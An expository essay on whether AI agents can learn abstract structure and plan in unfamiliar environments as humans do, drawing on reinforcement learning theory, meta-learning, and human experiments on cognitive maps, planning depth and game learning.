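# Can AI Systems Learn Abstract Structure and Plan in New Environments as People Do?

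## What it means to learn structure and plan somewhere new

Research on adaptive agents is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with systems that can act sensibly in unfamiliar settings. It borrows heavily from cognitive science because people can already do this. A person can enter a strange building, or start a game without its manual, and within minutes know enough about how things work there to make plans. This takes at least two abilities, learning abstract structure and planning. Learning abstract structure means finding a compact rule or relation that many different-looking situations share, such as "these items form a chain". Planning means choosing actions by predicting the results of sequences of actions one has not yet experienced. Researchers disagree about how far artificial agents have these abilities, what would count as evidence, and where the abilities have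 to come from.

Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, give the example of a household robot on its first day in a new home. The owner asks it to clean the bathroom. The robot knows roughly how houses are laid out, so it tries the likely doors. On the way, it passes clothes hampers in several rooms. When the owner later asks for the laundry, a good robot goes straight to the hampers.

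The robot needs several abilities, and it could have some without the others. It has to explore, since nobody gave it a floor plan. It has to remember the hampers, although they had nothing to do with the bathroom. It has to plan a route through rooms it has never walked in that order, because with perfect memory but no planning it could only retrace its steps. If one door opens only when another is shut, it has to infer that rule. If the owner just looks unhappily at the kitchen, it has to infer the goal as well. Ritter and colleagues have the owner state each task, whereas the test games of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) have no stated objective.

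### A small world with hidden rules

Terms are easier to define exactly in a room of square tiles than in a house. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) presents software that generates millions of such rooms. One example contains a blue pyramid, a purple square, a green circle and a yellow circle. The agent can step forward, turn left or right, pick up one object at a time and put it down. If it puts the pyramid next to the purple square, both disappear and a red circle takes their place. The goal is to get the red circle next to the green one. If the agent puts the purple square next to the yellow circle, the task becomes unsolvable until the room resets.

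The agent knows none of this at the start. It sees only a patch of tiles in front of it. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it receives a single reward at the end of an episode if it has met the goal.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning to act from rewards of this sort. Its standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states. In the room, a state specifies where every object lies, where the agent stands, which way it faces and what it carries. A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so the fusing of pyramid and square is part of T. R assigns a reward to each step, so the goal is part of R. The last item,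 p, gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Because our agent sees only a patch of the room rather than the whole state, the room is strictly speaking a *partially observable* MDP, and the agent needs memory of what it has already seen to help infer the rest.

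In this notation, the robot infers the rules by estimating T, infers the goal by estimating R, and plans by using both estimates to compare sequences of actions before taking them. Ritter and colleagues use the same split to distinguish an environment from a task. An environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, together with a probability distribution over reward functions. Each task uses one reward function drawn from that distribution, so the robot can be given different chores in the same house.

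RL methods differ in whether they estimate T at all. The glossary of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) defines model-free algorithms as those that learn a policy directly, without building a model of the environment, and model-based algorithms as those that learn a model and use it to plan actions. A typical model-free agent would learn one number for each state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows if it acts well afterwards. It would come to rate "put the pyramid down beside the purple square" highly without representing that a red circle results. If the reward were then given for putting the pyramid next to the green circle instead, an agent following its old estimates would destroy the pyramid it needs, and it would have to relearn those estimates from new rewards. A model-based agent would still have its model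 of which objects fuse, so it could plan again once it had found the new goal. But the computation needed to search through a model is slow, and a wrong model leads to confident bad plans. Lake and colleagues hold that people use both kinds of learning, sometimes in competition.

### Learning to learn, and learning without changing weights

An agent could practise in this one room for thousands of episodes and master it, and still be helpless in the next. Meta-learning is the usual remedy. The designer trains the system on a whole family of related tasks, so that what it acquires is a way of learning any member of the family quickly. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, call the family a task distribution, since training and test tasks are random draws from it. For agents that face several tasks in each new environment,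 Ritter and colleagues write the training objective as

E over environments e [ E over reward functions r in e [ J(e, r; θ) ] ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and J for the expected reward in environment e when r defines the goal. The two averages matter a good deal. No fixed route through a room does well when the rooms keep changing, and no fixed destination does well when the goals keep changing inside a room. The weights that score highest should be ones that make the agent experiment early, store what it finds and reuse it for goals it has not seen. Whether training actually finds such weights is an empirical matter.

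Meta-learning lets an agent adapt quickly in use, but it requires much heavier training beforehand. Nikulin and colleagues point out that a meta-learning agent needs thousands of different tasks before it generalizes.

In-context learning is the agent's adaptation after training ends. The weights stay fixed, and what the agent learns about this particular room is held in its memory or in the input it receives. A language model playing the tile game would have its past moves in its input, including the one that turned a pyramid and a square into a circle, and could use that result right away. *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had already described networks that can store information rapidly, independently of changes in their connection weights. Meta-learning and in-context learning therefore describe different stages, training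 and use, often of the same system.

The label "model-free" describes the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, so it does not establish whether the trained agent has a model of its surroundings. A model-free algorithm, applied over enough different rooms, might produce a network that plans when it is used, which is what Ritter and colleagues set out to achieve.

### How new is new?

Suppose an agent has trained on many rooms and enters another. Its success means little until one knows what changed.

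The smallest change is a new instance of a known family of tasks. For example, the pyramid starts in a different corner or a wall divides the room, while the rules and the goal stay the same as in training. Success shows that the agent learned a general procedure rather than memorizing a sequence of turns. But in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) counts this only as "local generalization", the handling of new points from a known distribution. He puts tests on unseen levels of a familiar video game in the same class.

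Handling a new combination of known rules requires more than handling a new instance. The agent has seen objects fuse and has had goals of the form "hold this object", but it has never been in a room where it must fuse two objects, fuse the product with a third and then hold the result. Kirk and colleagues call generalizing by recombining known parts and rules "systematicity", as when an agent that has learned the basics of stacking blocks can stack them in new configurations. Claiming transfer here means claiming that the agent learned the parts separately. An agent that had stored a million complete recipes might pass every test on new instances but fail this one. Because the room's rules are hidden, the agent must also find out which of the rules it knows apply there.

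None of the stored parts fits a new kind of rule. For example, an object might change when the agent walks round it, or the "turn left" action might start turning the agent right. *NovGrid* (2022) sorts such changes into object novelties and action novelties. The agent can carry over only much more general expectations and habits, such as expecting objects to persist or changing one thing at a time and watching what happens. Specific knowledge may even do harm if the agent keeps explaining everything it sees by fusing.

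Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, offer a way to express these differences in probabilities. They divide an agent's world model, its internal representation of the environment, into levels. The lowest, Ω₁, covers the case at hand: in this room, pyramid plus purple square makes a red circle. Higher levels Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on hold principles that apply across cases, such as "objects placed side by side can fuse". After observations e, the agent's belief in a whole stack of models should be proportional to

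P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × P(Ω₂ | Ω₃) × …

The first factor measures how well the specific model predicts what happened. The others measure how plausible each level is, given the one above it. An agent that already expects fusing can settle on the right Ω₁ after seeing one pyramid disappear. An agent without that expectation must still consider alternatives, such as that purple squares vanish on the tenth move. A preference among explanations that fit the same data is an inductive bias, and in this scheme transfer means carrying a good one into a new environment. A new kind of rule is a risk because the higher levels may give the true explanation almost no probability.

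The boundaries between these cases depend on what the learner already knows. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a grid where at first only a yellow key opens the door and later only a blue one does. The rule has changed for an agent that learned "the yellow key opens the door", but an agent that learned "one of these keys opens the door, so try them" can still use its rule. A change can also look new without requiring any adaptation. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) discusses a Monopoly board with one color swapped for another, which would not hinder even a player that cannot adapt. A claim about novelty therefore needs a description of what the system encountered in training, which is hard to give for a model trained on a large share of the internet.

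Chollet also asks whether the situation is new to the agent's developer. If a programmer wrote every possible rule of the tile world into the agent, a room might still be new to the agent, but the programmer would have done much of the generalizing.

### Three readings of "as people do"

An AI system could learn and plan as people do in its results, its efficiency or its process. An agent matches human results if it solves the rooms that people solve. It could do that by trying every placement of every object, resetting whenever it falls into the trap, until it gets the reward. Such an agent would not match human efficiency, because a person would need far fewer moves. Matching the human process means solving the rooms by similar means, such as forming a hypothesis about the rule, testing it and planning with it. An agent can match the human process without matching human efficiency. For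 example, it might write down explicit rules and search through them much as a careful person would, yet explore so badly that it needs fifty times the moves. Another agent might match a person move for move by using statistical regularities in how the rooms are generated, without representing any rule.

How a system does a task matters because it affects what the system can do next. Lake and colleagues give the example of *Frostbite*, an Atari game about building an igloo. Someone who understands the game can try for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by only a little, with little or no retraining. High scores on the original goal do not show whether a system could do the same. Kumar and colleagues make a related argument about meta-learning, that several strategies can do well on held-out tasks and nothing guarantees that the system learned the one its designers intended. Adaptation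 may not require a human-like process, however. Ying and colleagues think world models are essential, but they allow that a large reactive system might get surprisingly far by generalizing from varied training data, and they treat the question as open.

Efficiency sounds like the easiest reading to measure, but one has to decide what to count. Chollet proposed to define intelligence itself as efficiency in acquiring skills. His complaint was that skill at any fixed task is for sale: with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, a developer can buy as much of it as desired. Each task therefore contributes, schematically, the expected value of

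(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

weighted by how much one values the task and averaged over a stated range of tasks. Chollet defines the terms through algorithmic complexity, H, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Priors are the fraction of the shortest adequate solution that the system's initial state already accounts for. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that performed best in training. If that program already copes with the test, the difficulty is zero, and success counts for nothing however impressive it looks.

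Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a string. Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He presents his definition as a useful one among many possible. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a simpler stand-in, action efficiency, which counts the moves an agent makes in an environment it has not seen. That measure omits internal computation and training, so an agent trained on a million tile rooms could match a person on action efficiency and still do poorly on Chollet's ratio. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

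One reviewer told Lake and colleagues that a network starting from nothing and a human with years of experience are solving different tasks. They agreed, and took this as support for their view that people never start from scratch, and that a machine meant to learn as people do will need rich prior knowledge too.

### Built in or learned

Lake and colleagues list what they call core ingredients of human intelligence. Two appear early in infancy: intuitive physics (objects persist and do not pass through one another) and intuitive psychology (agents have goals and pursue them efficiently). The others include building causal models, composing new ideas from old parts, and learning to learn. Lake and colleagues claim only that these ingredients must be present and in use when a person or machine meets a new task. They describe themselves as "agnostic with regards to the origins of the key ingredients",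 although readers often take the paper as a demand that engineers build the ingredients in.

Chollet argues outright that general AI systems should hard-code the principles of Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that humans start life with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. His argument rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which he summarizes as the principle that learning from data requires making assumptions about it. On this view, people learn so fast because some of their assumptions are innate.

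Botvinick and colleagues of the AI company DeepMind, replying to Lake and colleagues, accept that human-like intelligence needs rich internal models and prior knowledge, but want agents to acquire both with as little hand-engineering as possible. They observe that physics and psychology are unusual in having mature sciences for a designer to copy from, and ask who would write the equivalent model for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They answer the complaint about extensive pre-training by pointing out that designers who build knowledge into a program draw on a lifetime of their own learning. They accept some built-in assumptions if these are very generic, such as an image network treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears. They describe meta-learning as "a novel route to install prior knowledge through learning rather than by hand".

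The theorem requires a system to have assumptions but doesn't specify how it gets them, so it doesn't settle which position is right. Kumar and colleagues challenge the learned position more directly. They note that a meta-learner has its own inductive biases, which influence what it learns from its training tasks. Even if a designer fills the training rooms with rules, the network may learn some statistical by-product of those rules instead. More varied training might fix this, or the network's architecture might have to change. In the tile world, hand-written knowledge of objects and fusing helps until a room violates it, while learned knowledge may not extend beyond rooms like those used in training. A new kind of rule is therefore difficult for both approaches.

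## How people learn structure and plan: laboratory evidence

Experiments with rats gave rise to the idea that an animal can learn the layout of a place separately from learning what rewards it offers. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary, describes three groups. The first found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. The second never found food and kept making many errors. The third found no food for ten days, then found it every day from day 11, and its errors dropped sharply on day 12. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well as the first from then on.

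One meal is too little to teach a whole route, so the third group must have learned most of the maze before there was any food in it. A simple model-free learner would have learned nothing in those ten days, because all its estimates of future reward would have stayed at zero. The first meal would then have raised its estimates only for the last turns before the food. Tolman called what the rats did latent learning, because it stayed hidden until they had a reason to use it, and he attributed it to a "cognitive map" of the maze.

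The rats might still have stored something less than a map, such as a list of which junction leads to which, but another of Tolman's experiments suggests that rats also learn the direction of food. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) describes how rats had to choose a new path after losing the one that had led them to food. They took a path like number 6, which pointed ahead and to the right, where the food had been. If they had learned only which behavior was rewarded, they should have taken path 9 or 10, the paths most like the old one.

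*Unpacking the navigation toolbox* reports that researchers still disagree about whether animals have cognitive maps. Most of them, it says, require a map to place several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between any two. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 paper through later cognitive psychology badly distorts it. For people, Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, favor something looser than a single coordinate system. They let participants explore a new environment freely and then sent them to targets. The routes and detours participants took most often were ones they had never traveled while exploring, so they were not replaying remembered routes. They also usually took the shortest path, even when a longer one passed through no more places. These results fit a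 graph of places joined by links, with rough local distances attached.

### Carrying a structure over to new material

The links in a graph can join places or any other things that follow one another, such as seasons or colleagues in a chain of command, so the same structure can have entirely different contents. In *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, Mark, Moran and colleagues (2020) tested whether people carry such a structure from one set of contents to another.

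Their graphs linked pictures, and two pictures could appear consecutively only if they were linked. In the hexagonal graphs, 36 pictures formed a regular grid that wrapped round at the edges. In the community graphs, 35 pictures formed five tight clusters, each linked to its neighbors by a few connecting pictures. Every picture in both kinds of graph had six links, so participants couldn't tell the kinds apart by counting neighbors. Participants never saw a graph drawn out. On the first day they learned two graphs of one kind from long sequences of pictures, and on the second day they learned a third graph with new pictures.

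In the main experiment, 30 people spent the first day on hexagonal graphs and 30 on community graphs, and all 60 got a hexagonal graph on the second day. This time they saw only separate pairs of linked pictures in scrambled order, and the experimenters left out some pairs. Each person then answered more than 200 questions, without feedback, about which of two pictures was fewer links from a target picture. In the critical questions, the two pictures were equally far from the target if people counted only the links they had seen, but one was nearer if they also counted a link that had never appeared. People could get these questions right only by inferring the missing link.

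People with hexagonal experience answered 54% of the critical questions correctly, while those with community experience answered 50% correctly, the level expected from guessing (p = 0.016, one-tailed). Across all the distance questions, the scores were 56% and 52%.

The comparison between groups matters more than the comparison with chance. A learner with no relevant experience can sometimes guess a missing link, because two pictures that share many neighbors are probably close. Mark and colleagues built a program that inferred missing links this way, and it beat chance. But the program uses nothing from earlier graphs, so it can't account for the effect that the previous day's graphs had on people.

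Their own model keeps two things apart: how abstract positions connect, and which picture sits at which position. With new pictures, it has to relearn only the second. It works out the kind of graph S and its size θ from the observed pairs O by

p(S, θ | O) ∝ p(O | θ, S) × p(θ | S) × p(S)

This has the same form as the stack of world models that Ying and colleagues proposed, in which a general expectation makes some specific explanations more likely than others. The model also inferred the missing links. However, its designers supplied it with both kinds of structure, so it does not explain how people learned one of them from a day of looking at pictures. Mark and colleagues leave open whether the brain stores structure as their model does.

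The effect was small, at four percentage points, and came from a subset of participants who inferred the links very reliably. Many others apparently transferred nothing. Because every group had training before the second day, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from a correct expectation helping and how much from a wrong one hurting. It does establish that some people can extract an abstract structure and use it on material that shares nothing else with the original.

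A second experiment, with 40 people, put everyone on a community graph on the second day and asked them to navigate it. Those who had learned community graphs the day before reached their targets in fewer steps and spent less time studying each pair. They also chose connecting pictures more often. Mark and colleagues could not tell from this experiment whether people had transferred the structure itself or just a useful habit of choosing connecting pictures.

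### Planning with part of the problem

Someone who knows the structure of a place still has to choose a route through it. If each turn of a game offers ten moves, there are a million ways to play the next six turns. Nobody considers them all, and much of the research on human planning is about what people leave out.

People may stop looking ahead after a few steps. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) illustrates the drawback with a game in which players trace a path through a grid, collecting gems, and may not pass the same point twice. Always going to the nearest gem amounts to a planning depth of one. This solves some grids, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to think up to eight gems ahead. Planning depth has no single definition, which matters when comparing numbers from different experiments.

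*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed estimates. In its game, an enlarged tic-tac-toe, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to line up four wins. The researchers inferred how players think by fitting a program to each player's moves. The program scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, then repeatedly extends whichever line of play looks best for both sides, dropping moves that look poor. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might. It predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to, and observers who knew the game could tell its play from human play only 55.4% of the time.

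Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth, the length of the best line in the program's search, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns, so better attention helped at least as much as deeper planning. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

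The estimated depth of four to six moves is less reliable than the increase in depth. It exceeds what players report and what earlier studies found. The program plans its first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely. It also stops searching at a random point, often long after further search could change its choice. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once its decision was unlikely to change, the estimates fell.

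People are better than that program at deciding when to stop. Examining another position takes time and effort, so it is worthwhile only if it might improve the move enough to justify them. A planner must therefore also decide what to think about next and when to act. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) links the time players spend on a move to how much the extra thinking is worth. But when van Opheusden and colleagues allowed people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, estimated depth rose with the limit while playing strength did not. In their model, this is because people overlooked more patterns when they had the most time.

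People can also save effort by simplifying the problem before they search it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use the example of someone pulling a coffee table across a living room. If the person's mental picture includes the table but leaves out the couch, the plan will look fine and the person will back into the couch. Leaving out the bookshelf on the far wall would do no harm. Ho and colleagues call such a partial picture a construal, c, and define its value as

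VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the simplified picture, and U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real room. The number of causes and effects included, |c|, represents mental effort. An obstacle is worth including if doing so saves three steps and adds one unit of effort, but not if the best plan would be the same without it.

To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ratings tended to be high for the obstacles that people should represent according to the theory. Because people might simply notice whatever lies near their path, a further experiment with 78 people used obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one. Afterwards, participants saw two possible positions and chose which one had held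 an obstacle. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

Two other groups served as controls to test whether planning explained what people remembered. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing something else, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. Their memories did not fully account for what the planners remembered. When obstacles stayed hidden until a participant pointed the mouse at them, people also tended to uncover the ones worth representing.

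This theory leaves open how people find the best construal. Ho and colleagues had a computer try every subset of the obstacles, but they don't claim that people do this. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, and planning with each of them is far more work than planning once with the full maze. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation. Its model starts simulating with very little represented. The simulation directs where the model looks next, and the model adds an object only when this search finds one that matters for the steps ahead. It represents only a small share of the objects in the end, but still predicts well.

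### The first minutes with a new game

The maze players could see the whole maze and knew how mazes work. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying a new environment in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They created 121 two-player board games by varying tic-tac-toe. Some have a larger board, some give one player an extra piece on the opening turn, and in some the first player to complete a line loses. Over 1,000 people took part in the experiments, and almost all the games were new to them.

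Collins and colleagues had 238 people read the rules of a game, look at an empty board and judge how the game was likely to end. They compared these answers with those of a program called the Intuitive Gamer. The program looks only one move ahead, scoring each possible move by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move partly at random, favoring those with better scores. To predict how a game will end, it plays a few simulated games against itself and checks who tends to win. Its predictions best matched the spread of human answers when it played about six games.

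The program accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgments from game to game. Half of the participants' judgments predicted the other half's about equally well (82%), so little was left to explain. A version that searched about five moves deep reached 65%, and one that played at random reached 47%. In a separate experiment, 302 people each played some of the games, once per game, and the Intuitive Gamer explained their moves best in 37 of 41 games.

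One step of lookahead is much less than the four to six moves that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated. Practice probably explains part of the difference, because their players had up to a hundred games to learn what a good position looks like. The two programs also count depth under different assumptions. And Collins and colleagues found that, within a single new game, deeper search explained late moves about as well as shallow search, perhaps because thinking ahead gets easier as fewer squares remain.

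People did fairly well with shallow thinking. For 78 of the games, the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play, and people's judgments tracked it reasonably closely (R² = 0.62). The Intuitive Gamer examines about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper version. But Collins and colleagues describe their games as new within a familiar genre, and how people plan in an unfamiliar one remains an open question.

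### A game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on such familiarity. They built a small platform game in which a figure must fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Players got no instructions. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways while keeping its layout, reward and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

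| What changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders looked normal but needed an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain colored blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hid what one could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures (coins for the monster, ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
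| As with background textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid where the plain-block objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the cues about objects disappeared together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors saved people time. When the objects were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone did in the original game. But people lost more time when they could not tell which parts of the screen were objects, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike. These expectations could help in almost any environment. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to acquire them before they learn what particular objects are for, though this match between what infants learn earlier and what helped players more is only suggestive.

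With every cue removed, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorizing the level. The least successful players were presumably the most likely to quit, so the 20-minute figure may understate how hard the game was.

### Is it fair to compare an adult with a network?

A common objection to comparing people with machines is that adults bring decades of experience to a new game, while a network trained from scratch brings none, so a human advantage is little evidence of who learns better. The altered games support part of this objection, since people needed eleven times as long on the same underlying game when the screen no longer looked familiar.

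As a control, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a simpler game, giving it an extra incentive to explore. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the climbable surfaces did not significantly affect its performance. People therefore probably struggled with the altered screens because they could no longer use what they knew, not just because the screens were harder to see. The agent needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers suspect this is because its image-processing network already treats similar patterns alike, which would mean that even this "blank" learner had a useful assumption built in.

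Prior knowledge of objects may not explain the whole gap. In the simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs, or 6,500 after a change of textures, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. At roughly 3,000 inputs a minute, the 20 minutes that people spent on the fully masked game come to about 60,000 inputs, which is still far below 4 million even though the masked game was larger. The calculation is rough, and players of the masked game still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. Researchers cannot remove everything an adult knows, so they cannot measure how fast people would learn without prior knowledge.

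The comparison is fair if the question is whether a machine can cope with a new environment as well as a person. The person's prior knowledge is then part of what the machine has to match, and its designers may supply the equivalent through any training they like. But comparing raw scores is unfair if the question is which learns more from the same experience. A better method is to vary the experience within each kind of learner. Mark and colleagues did this with two groups of people who had comparable life experience but had seen different graphs the day before. Researchers can do the same with a network by training two copies on differently structured tasks and testing whether the difference helps them on a third. A language model trained on much of the internet may even have the advantage in prior experience, since it has seen more written descriptions of games than any person has.

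### Where people go wrong

The knowledge that makes people faster can also keep them from exploring. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

A correct grasp of the structure can also mislead people. In Mark and colleagues' community graphs, people who expected clusters preferred the pictures that connected clusters, even when these led away from the target. The Intuitive Gamer explained some board games poorly, including some where completing a line loses, the reverse of the usual aim. Collins and colleagues note that people may miss an immediate winning move on a crowded board.

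A machine that plans by a human-like process should therefore share some of these failures. It should do better after practice on the same structure with different pictures, and keep in mind the obstacles that affect its route while losing track of others. It should also deliberate more when the choice depends on it, and sometimes miss a hidden reward. A program with perfect memory that searched every possible sequence of moves would beat most people but resemble them less, so there is no reason to copy human mistakes if the goal is only a capable agent.

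"Human level" can mean the average score or the score of the people who found the structure. On the missing-link questions, people with the right experience averaged 54%, so a machine that scored 60% would beat the human average but still do worse than the participants who had found the structure.

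## What theory says an agent must learn

In Mark and colleagues' experiment, a day spent on hexagonal graphs helped people with a third graph because it was also hexagonal. That experience could not have helped them with a randomly linked graph. Theorists have tried to work out in general when earlier experience can help in a new environment, and what an agent must know about an environment to act well in it.

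### Why no learner is best everywhere

Suppose a room contains ten pairs of objects, and each pair either fuses or does not. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rooms. An agent that has tried nine pairs has ruled out all but two of them, which differ only in whether the last pair fuses. If all 1,024 rooms are equally likely, the agent has an even chance of predicting the last pair correctly, whether it expects the pattern so far to continue or to break.

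This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem that Chollet invokes. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for a learner that must assign each case one of |Y| possible labels. If every assignment of labels is equally likely, then every algorithm, whatever its training data, has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on new cases, the same as random guessing. Practice can therefore help only if the environments an agent meets share some structure and the agent prefers explanations that fit it.

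The premise that all worlds are equally likely is strange, because almost all of those worlds have no pattern. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ computer programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be compressed by more than ten bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur in the real world. It also cites results showing that preferring simple explanations is enough to learn from simple data.

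*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates that preference for simplicity with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Nearly everyone expects 5 next, which is the simpler continuation, but the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also produces 1, 2, 3, 4, and then 29. A preference for simplicity helps a robot much less in finding the bathroom in a new home. A house with the bathroom beside the kitchen is no more complicated than one with the bathroom beside the bedroom, so the robot needs a narrower bias that suits houses.

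### How training can supply the bias

Ortega and colleagues explain how meta-learning can provide such a bias in networks with memory. Their argument relies on Bayesian inference, which weighs explanations by their prior plausibility and how well they fit the data, as Ying and colleagues' formula describes.

Suppose a robot trains in many houses. In half of them the doors are loose and open on 80% of pushes, while in the rest they are stiff and open on 20%. The robot cannot see which kind of house it is in, and has to predict whether the next push will work. A Bayesian learner that knew these figures would reason as follows.

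| Pushes so far | Probability that the doors are loose | Probability that the next push works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One success | 80% | 68% |
| Two successes | 94% | 76% |
| One success, one failure | 50% | 50% |

After one success, the probability that the house has loose doors is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The predicted probability that the next push succeeds is the average of the success rates for the two kinds of house, weighted by how probable each kind now is, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

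A network can arrive at 68% without having Bayes' rule or the two kinds of house built in. If 1,000 training houses are split evenly between loose and stiff, the first push works in 400 loose houses and 100 stiff ones. The second push works in 320 of those 400 and 20 of those 100, which is 340 of the 500, or 68%. The frequencies in the training data agree with Bayes' rule because the houses where the first push worked are mostly loose. If training penalizes the network for poor predictions, its best answer after one success is 68%.

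The general argument has the same form. Let θ be the kind of environment, P(θ) its share of the training tasks, and τ a whole sequence of observations. The network assigns each sequence a probability π(τ), and its penalty is −log π(τ), known as the log-loss. The average penalty over training is then

−Σ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

This is smallest when π(τ) = P(τ), the Bayesian learner's mixture of explanations. The training distribution P(θ) becomes the learner's prior expectation. To use that prior, the network must retain whatever matters from its past observations, which in the house is how many pushes worked and how many failed.

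The argument assumes that the network is large enough to represent the best predictor and that training finds it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behavior exactly. In ten tasks, a network predicted random draws such as coin flips. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, so it also had to decide when to stop exploring. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian learner, and separate training runs produced the same behavior.

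Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory states with the running totals that an ideal learner would keep, and could translate each into the other with little error. This is weak evidence by itself, because the memory states of untrained networks often translated about as well. The match between the networks' behavior and the ideal learner's is stronger evidence. But none of these tasks involved a map or a plan, and each episode lasted only 20 steps, so the results don't show how close a network comes to the ideal in a richer environment.

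### What happens outside the training tasks

The guarantee depends on the new environment being one of the kinds in the training distribution. Suppose a prediction's loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A standard bound then says that the Bayesian learner's total loss, over a sequence of any length, is at most −log₂ P(θ) bits more than that of a learner that knew the kind of environment θ from the start. Here P(θ) is the share of training environments that were of kind θ. The extra loss is at most one bit for loose or stiff doors, each with a share of one half, and about ten bits for a kind of house that made up one in a thousand of the training houses. For a kind that never appeared, P(θ) is zero and the bound sets no limit.

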